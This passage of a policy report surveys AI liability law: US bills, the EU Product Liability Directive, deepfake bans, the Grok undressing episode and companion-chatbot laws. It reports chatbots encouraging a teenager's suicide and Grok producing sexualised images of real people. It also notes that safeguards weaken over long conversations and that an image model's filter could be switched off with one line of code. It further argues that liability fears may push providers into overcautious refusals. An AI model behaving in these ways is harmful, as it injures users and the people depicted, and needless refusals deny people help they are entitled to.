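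| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | AI developers | Not against strict liability claims |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model state bill, 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Depends on the type of defect and the state's law |
| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | Developers whose agents cause harm | No |

Three members of the House, one of them a Republican, followed in December by releasing a draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also have a bill specifically on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

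### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has already enacted a much smaller change, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, it has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a delivery company whose robot hits a pedestrian cannot use the defense that the robot chose the route.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and it leaves the usual defences in place, so it imposes nothing like strict liability. Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, an online guide, lists four of these defences: the AI did not cause the injury, nobody could have foreseen the harm, the claimant was partly to blame, and the defendant took ordinary care.

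A developer cannot argue that its model acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. When a system behaves unpredictably, the two arguments are nearly the same, so the foreseeability defence may allow much of the argument that is forbidden. A claimant would answer that the general type of harm was foreseeable even if the exact words or actions were not. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold a developer responsible for a defective model's harmful output whether or not anyone foresaw that particular output.

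### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Unlike the American bills, the EU's rules are already law. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that EU consumers have been able to claim for defective products under common rules since 1985. A new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces those rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable regardless of fault.

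The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, so a firm that puts its name on an AI agent built from someone else's model is liable too, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. The company that made the model can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

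A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to design a better product. The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the software, including for faulty updates and missing security updates. This avoids much of the AI LEAD Act's problem with the time of sale.

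The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. An individual suing an AI company would often have no hope of proving all three, so the Directive helps in two ways. One is that a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American courts already give litigants broad powers of this kind, but many European courts do not.

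The other is a set of presumptions, which the company can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely.

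Compensation under the Directive is narrower than under the AI LEAD Act. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. As ActuIA notes, a customer whose AI agent causes them only financial loss gets nothing.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which every member state had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Progress has been slow. The first state adopted its law around the start of that year, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria ended its public consultation on 12 November and that its government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

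Delays in putting the Directive into national law matter to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. National courts must read existing law in line with the Directive where possible, but they cannot create new legislation. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that court guidance will take some time even in the states that are ready, because the rules apply only to new products.

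In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which the EU later dropped. It would have applied to claims that depend on someone's fault. These include claims against a business that used an AI system carelessly, and claims for losses that product liability leaves out, such as a job applicant's losses after being rejected by a biased program. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

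The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. It was also promising to reduce the burden of regulation on business. The withdrawal left these claims to 27 national laws.

Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, about gaps in the law. The interview was prompted partly by incidents in which agents caused harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive is little use in such cases, because it applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the political centre is divided over a new law.

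### Case B under the two laws

Suppose a sixteen-year-old talks to a chatbot about suicide for several months, the chatbot encourages the idea, and the teenager dies. The parents sue the developer, which also runs the service.

Under the AI LEAD Act, they would probably first claim that the chatbot's design was defective. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a better design was available, for example one that ended such conversations and directed the user to a crisis line. That would be fairly easy to prove if other chatbots already did this. It would be easier still if the company had broken a safety statute, because the bill treats a product that violates one as defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses. California's SB 243, which requires crisis protocols, might qualify as such a statute.

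The parents could also claim that the company gave no adequate warning. A company need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. The parents would still have to prove that the company knew of the danger or should have foreseen it. A claim for a broken promise would depend on whether the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers. The company's precautions would be irrelevant to a claim on the fourth ground.

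Causation remains the hardest part to prove. The bill lets a court infer that there was a defect and that it caused the harm if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. That inference would seldom help in a suicide case, where the records of the conversations with the model would matter more.

The parents face an earlier obstacle under the Directive, because although the chatbot is software and therefore a product, the Directive's preamble excludes information as such. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed harmful health advice. The developer would argue that its chatbot also only supplied words. The parents would answer that they object to how the software behaves, including its tendency to agree with a vulnerable user and its failure to stop. The parents' argument seems better, since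 a newspaper doesn't respond to its reader, but no court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

To succeed, the claimants have to show that the chatbot lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect, given that teenagers would foreseeably use it. They need not prove carelessness or an alternative design. They can ask for the company's test results and internal reports, and if the company withholds them, the court presumes a defect. They can also argue that the model's complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, so they need only show that it is likely. The company may respond that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Most member states recognise this defence, but it would be hard to maintain after several well-publicised deaths.

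The Directive therefore makes the case easier to prove, if it applies at all. The AI LEAD Act more clearly applies, since its findings mention teenagers who died after exploitation by a chatbot, and it would compensate emotional distress without a medical diagnosis. In Europe, a model on the market before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules unless the company later changes it substantially.

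### The cost to small firms and to innovation

A single claim may put a two-person firm out of business, while a large developer can pay for lawyers and insurance. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app for other people to use, argues that the new Directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software. The Directive also ends the rule that people must bear the first €500 of damage a product does to their property, which makes small claims possible. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the changes to lead to more claims.

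A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, replied to the innovation objection: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a fair answer for obvious failures. It is less helpful for a model that gives good medical advice to thousands of people and bad advice to one, because a company afraid of being sued by that one person may stop the model from giving medical advice at all.

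Nobody yet knows how large this effect would be for AI. The Directive is too new, Congress has passed none of the American bills, and AB 316 has been in force for less than a year. The best evidence comes from other industries, and it is mixed. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that across American manufacturing industries, moderate liability costs went with more innovation, while very high costs went with less. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that when states limited the liability of healthcare providers, inventors patented fewer medical devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer ones.

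The same two economists later found a serious drawback to liability. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they studied American companies that sold plastics for medical implants. After the suppliers' liability risk rose sharply, innovation in implants fell, though the suppliers' own innovation did not. Some suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers because the sales were worth little to them compared with the possible damages. An AI developer might similarly forbid small firms to use its model in medicine. Selling access to models is developers' main business, so they have more to lose by turning customers away than the plastics companies did, but they could still refuse the riskiest ones.

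This suggests that the effect on small firms depends as much on who in the supply chain bears liability as on how strict it is. The American bills try to keep liability with the developer. The AI LEAD Act lets a blameless deployer out of the lawsuit if the developer can pay, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) presents its ban on contracts that shift liability as protection for small and medium-sized companies. The Directive gives less protection to a small firm that sells a product under its own name, because the firm has to pay the victim first and then pursue its supplier. It does let a manufacturer agree not to reclaim damages from a small company that supplied a software component. None of these rules helps a small company that trains its own model, because both the AI LEAD Act and the Directive treat it the same way as Google.

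## The view that specific outputs should be banned: sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Legislators have agreed on banning fake sexual images of real people more readily than on almost anything else to do with AI, because the harm is clear and hardly anyone argues that people should be free to make them. The image is itself the injury, and the victim is a particular person who can point to it. A family suing over a chatbot's advice, by contrast, has to prove that the advice led to a death.

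The US Senate passed the main federal law by unanimous consent, according to Tech Policy Press, and the House passed it 409 to 2, according to LegisLetter's *S. 146*. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland supported adding a ban to the AI Act, while Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the rest of the package and make the law less predictable.

Bans are more disputed when the picture shows nobody real. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress then passed a narrower law on obscene images. British law treats a realistic computer-made picture of a child much like a photograph. AI weakens the American court's reasoning somewhat, since a model may have been trained on photographs of real abuse.

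Even when everyone agrees that an image is unlawful, legislators still have to decide who must stop it. For images of adults, the rules look like this:

| Stage | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | No general offence | AI Act bans it for businesses and other organisations; national criminal laws vary | Crime in England and Wales since February 2026 |
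| Sharing it | Crime since May 2025 | States must make the worst cases a crime by June 2027 | Crime in England and Wales since January 2024 |
| Hosting it | Removal within 48 hours of a request, since May 2026 | Platforms must act on notices of illegal content | Platforms have duties under the Online Safety Act |
| Supplying the tool | No ban, though Minnesota has one | Banned since 2 December 2026, with conditions | Government announced a ban in December 2025 |

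### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a U.S. federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. The offence covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. It took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains.

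If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The person did not consent to its publication.
2. The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. The picture is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher intended harm or caused it. Psychological, financial or reputational harm is enough.

If the forgery shows a child, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish a forgery can bring up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child. Images that already count as child pornography are still covered by older federal laws, which carry much longer sentences.

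The offence has two large gaps. It covers only publication, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake and keeps it. The Act also borrows its definition of an intimate image from an earlier statute, under which the image must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or sexual acts or fluids. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would normally fall outside that definition, however humiliating it was.

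Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had a separate duty to let people report intimate images published without their consent. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed written request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to any that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not to email or broadband providers.

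This duty is broader than the crime, because it has no exception for matters of public concern and the victim need not show harm. It also encourages platforms to remove too much, because they risk a penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but are immune from claims over removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the decision. A politician could therefore try to use the duty to remove a real and newsworthy photograph. Congress evidently thought this risk less harmful than letting fake nudes circulate for longer, since two days is already a long time.

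The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, including against non-profit organisations, and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites around the time the duty began (Newsroom America, 20 May). In September it told victims where to report a platform that misses the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it scheduled an event for librarians in December (*Understanding the Take It Down Act*, 2026). Warnings and public education are a reasonable start, but they give little idea of how a platform would behave if it decided to resist.

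The Act gives victims no right to sue the platform, but a court must order anyone convicted to pay restitution. In January 2026 the Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them.

### The EU's ban on tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit two kinds of AI system: those that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but these prohibitions have applied only since 2 December.

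Banning every system that can make such a picture would outlaw most image generators, so the EU added conditions, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make the forbidden images, as with an app that advertises undressing women. The provider of any other system, such as a general image generator, breaks the law only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

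Precautions can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it sees or others report. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This is close to a negligence standard, except that a regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

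A deployer breaks the AI Act only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, so a shop that uses a badly protected image generator for advertisements does not. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but only those that make someone appear to take part in sexually explicit activity and are likely to cause serious harm.

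The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky points out. That concession makes sense for most of the AI Act but is odd here, because a company whose only product digitally undresses people in photographs may be very small. If its turnover is €1 million, its maximum fine is €70,000. Losing the EU market and criminal prosecution under other laws are more serious threats to such a company.

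Providers are already subject to the ban, but its key terms are still unsettled. The European Commission is consulting on guidelines for it until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the prohibitions rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and complains that companies can still export systems banned in the EU.

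### The UK's separate offences

Britain has mostly relied on criminal offences, introduced in stages. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake, has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. These offences came into force in February 2026. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker intended harm or shared the image, so the creation offence covers images kept private, which the American Act does not.

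Making or possessing realistic fake child abuse images was already illegal. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI system designed to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Because the system must be designed for that purpose, the offence does not cover a general-purpose model that a criminal misuses. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on nudification apps that target adults.

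### The Grok images

The main test of these laws came when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress people. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owned X at the time. From late December 2025, people replied to women's photographs and asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, where the women could also see them.

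The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *The New York Times* put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more over nine days. Neither estimate shows how many of the images were illegal. The campaign group included people in swimwear and did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. But even if only a small fraction did, no human forger could have made them that quickly.

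Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days, and India's government demanded that X act. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general did so two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings under its law on large platforms on 26 January. In February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of a wider inquiry.

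xAI moved before any of the investigations had produced a decision. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying customers, which critics took as putting a price on the abuse. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying customers or anyone else. The fix was incomplete. Particle.news' *Ashley St. Clair Sues xAI Over Grok Deepfakes* cites reports that Grok still made sexualised images outside X itself, and when Reuters reporters tested the chatbot later in January, it complied with 45 of their first 55 requests for such images.

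The company has blamed users. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, writes that Musk first joined in, calling a picture of himself in a bikini "perfect", and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Police arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

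### St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings and the other lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, takes the opposite view. She sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made explicit images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14. Her complaint does not name the users who asked for the pictures. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists her claims, including strict liability for defective design, negligence, public nuisance and violation of privacy. The AI LEAD Act would write this kind of product liability case into federal law, but St. Clair has to bring hers without it.

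So far the parties have mostly fought over where the case should be heard. A federal judge refused St. Clair an immediate order against xAI and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). xAI had meanwhile sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms were irrelevant because she was suing over what others had done to her picture, not her own use of X. The New York court ordered the transfer. In July the judge refused to suspend it while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI was still arguing that its own suit against her should proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says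 Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

A federal judge in California reached a different result in September, refusing to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images or send it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. One difficulty with xAI's argument, according to KQED, was that a plaintiff had joined the social network in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. None of these rulings decides whether xAI must pay for the images, but they show a weakness in relying on lawsuits over such images, because a victim who once clicked "agree" may spend months arguing about the terms of service before a judge considers the harm.

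xAI also went to court against a ban on tools. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has prohibited apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the US Justice Department supported the company. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes the judge's finding that the ban responds directly to "the unique harms stemming from the new technology". This is a preliminary ruling, and xAI may still win.

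Masnick thinks that it should. He condemns both the apps and Grok, but argues that Minnesota's legislators drafted the law so broadly that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". If Congress adopted the White House's March framework, Minnesota would probably have to stop penalising a company for images that its users choose to make.

The legal definitions may matter more than the lawsuits. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, with their intimate parts covered. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover such pictures, and the EU ban expressly excludes realistic images in which "intimate parts are not revealed". The British definition includes people covered only by underwear, though it is unclear how courts will treat a bikini. The EU passed its ban after the Grok episode, with such apps in mind, but xAI could have let users make a large share of the pictures without breaking it.

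### Testing that may be illegal

The EU's ban requires companies to check that their safeguards work, which is also common sense. For images of adults, testers can use consenting volunteers or invented faces. They have no such option for images of children, because if they ask a model for an abuse image and the safeguards fail, they will have made one. Making or possessing it may be a serious crime whatever their reason, and US federal law has no general exception for safety testing.

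One reply is that a developer can test indirectly, by checking whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes ordinary images of children, without asking for the combination. A model that can do both can probably combine them, so the developer may decide to remove one of the abilities. These checks are useful early on, but they do not measure whether the finished product's filters would stop a determined user.

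The other reply is to change the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection charities, examine models for this purpose. The EU regulation also allows legitimate testing, but only where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which excuses people who handle abuse material for a lawful reason. A company that operates in several member states would have to check the law in each. Authorised testing seems clearly better than leaving developers to guess what is legal, provided that the authority limits who may test and what happens to the images. Offenders could easily exploit an exception open to anyone who claimed to be a researcher.

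### Image models that anyone can download

xAI could change Grok in an afternoon because Grok runs on its own computers. Nobody can do that for an open-weight image model that people have already downloaded, and a user can train such a model further on photographs of a particular person. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular downloadable model, came with a filter that users could switch off by changing a line or so of code. In 2023 researchers at Stanford also found more than 1,000 known child abuse images among the pictures listed in LAION-5B, a dataset that its developers had drawn on.

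The EU has tried to allow for this. When regulators decide which corrections are reasonable, they can consider how a company released its system, including whether the release was open-source. A provider is also responsible only for what people can do without "significant technical modification". Deleting a filter with one line of code is surely not significant, but training a model on new pictures for several hours might be, although plenty of amateurs can do it from a guide. The Commission's guidelines will have to define which modifications are significant. Whatever they decide, developers of downloadable models will have a strong reason to take sexual images out of the training data, since that is harder to undo than a filter.

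Legislators have fewer choices for models already in circulation. They can act against websites that distribute versions adapted for sexual images, and Britain's proposed offence would let police act against someone who merely possesses a model built to depict child abuse. These measures make the tools harder to find, but they cannot prevent a careful person with an old copy from using it, so the law has to rely on punishing the user.

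### Case A under these laws

Suppose a man uses an app to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a realistic nude and posts it on a social network, where she finds it the next morning.

In the United States, a man who posts a sexual deepfake of a woman without her consent is probably committing a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The platform must take the image down within 48 hours of her request, but she has to find any other copies and send a separate request to each platform hosting them. If he emails the image to her office instead, he may still be committing the crime, but the email provider doesn't have to remove it. Federal law does not punish the owner of the app he used just for supplying the tool, though state law may if she lives in Minnesota.

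In the EU, the app's owner is now breaking the law if the app's purpose is to undress people or if its safeguards are inadequate. Whether the man who made and posted the picture has committed a crime depends on the country. The 2024 directive may not cover the picture, because a plain nude does not necessarily show sexually explicit activity. In England, he committed one offence by making the picture and another by posting it, and Ofcom can penalise a platform that fails in its duties to deal with such images.

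If he never shows the deepfake to anyone, only the English law clearly makes him a criminal, and she will probably never find out. If she is 16, he may have made child pornography, which is a much more serious crime in all three places, and the app's owner faces far greater legal risk. If the app runs on his own laptop, there is no account for a company to close and no record of his request for police to obtain.

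## The view that chatbot providers should have to prevent harm to users and others

Some legislators have given chatbot providers a continuing duty to watch for danger and respond to it, because a harmful conversation may contain no single message that a legislator could sensibly forbid. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot, so it is a deployer, and for the largest chatbots it is also the developer. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every night for six months may get hundreds of sympathetic replies, each harmless by itself, and see less and less of other people. A ban is better suited to sexual deepfakes, where the forbidden thing is a single picture.

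### Why the provider

Some evidence suggests that harm grows with use. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Long conversations also weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

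Usually only the provider can see this happening, because it has the whole conversation, while a parent or doctor knows only what the user tells them. The provider can also stop the conversation. Many users are children, too. When Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis of one of the bills discussed below, says that many studies indicate that these chatbots are addictive.

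However, the provider sees only text, so it often cannot tell whether a user is suicidal or writing a novel. A company that fears penalties may end a conversation with someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts simple voice-activated speakers, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, and bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do and not on how the company advertises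 it.

SB 243 requires an operator to tell users that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator also may not offer the chatbot to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. SB 243 sets no standard for how well the protocol must work, so a company whose filter missed half of all suicidal messages could argue that it had complied. A claimant would answer that such a protocol prevents very little.

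If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. A weakness of these rules is that a company can avoid knowing a user's age by not asking.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services. Legislators had first planned independent audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some support because they replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games.

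Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In case B, the parents could bring this claim without having to prove that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

### Adam's Law

California replaced the rules for minors within a year. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also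 take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

Under California's chatbot law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or quickly connect the child to a crisis line. This is weaker than the requirement to alert parents that Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help families prove causation.

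Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can also sue, but only for actual harm, without the $1,000 minimum in SB 243. Independent audits have returned, with a first deadline of January 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California will apparently have the suicide protocol for all users but almost no companion chatbot rules specifically for children.

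OpenAI supported the law. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) had called an earlier version a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

### Other states and Congress

Twelve states have companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require the provider to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users, and they differ mainly in their additional requirements.

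| State | Notable feature |
|---|---|
| New York | No additional duties for minors |
| Hawaii | No exception for business chatbots |
| Oregon | Further intervention, based on clinical practice, if a user remains suicidal after a referral |
| Washington | Chatbot may not claim to be human to any user |
| Colorado | Provider must estimate users' ages; chatbot may not pose as a doctor, dietitian or lawyer |
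| Connecticut | Provider may not offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |

Connecticut's rule is by far the strictest. Elsewhere, a provider can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures to prevent harm, but in Connecticut it has to keep minors away from a chatbot that could foreseeably cause it. Since almost any general-purpose model can be prompted to produce something harmful, a cautious provider might exclude minors from its service altogether.

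More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are helping to draft some of these bills and are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. How a law defines a companion chatbot may therefore matter more than the duties it imposes.

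In Congress, the House had passed the KIDS Act by late August, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The KIDS Act includes a chatbot bill that resembles SB 243, with disclosures, breaks after three hours and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would go further and ban AI companions for minors. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 2027 will lapse.

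### Florida's case against OpenAI

These laws mostly protect users from self-harm. Some states also require protocols for users who may attack others, and Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from encouraging a child to do so. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to go much further and prosecute the company.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the accused plan the attack. His legal theory relies on Florida's treatment of anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as if they had committed it themselves (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Uthmeier also subpoenaed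 OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In June the state filed a civil suit accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety.

In a statement quoted by FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had identified the suspect's account after the shooting and told the police.

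The criminal theory looks weak under existing law because prosecutors normally have to prove that a helper meant the crime to happen, and it is hard to see who at OpenAI did. Uthmeier, quoted by The Capitolist (2026), argues that a chatbot that "picks the hour, chooses the place" is taking part in the crime, and that the company behind it is more than a bystander.

In September Uthmeier proposed a new law. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would apply to companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties would include fines, an outside monitor and suspension in the state. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that Uthmeier plans to seek the legislation in the session that begins in March 2027, and that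 he also wants companies held accountable when scammers use their platforms.

A law that required prosecutors to prove fault would be easy to defend, because it would punish only companies that knowingly or carelessly let a chatbot plan attacks. Without that requirement, a company with good safeguards could be convicted because one determined user got past them. In its March framework, the White House said states should not be allowed to penalise developers for third parties' crimes, which either version would do.

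### When must a provider call the police?

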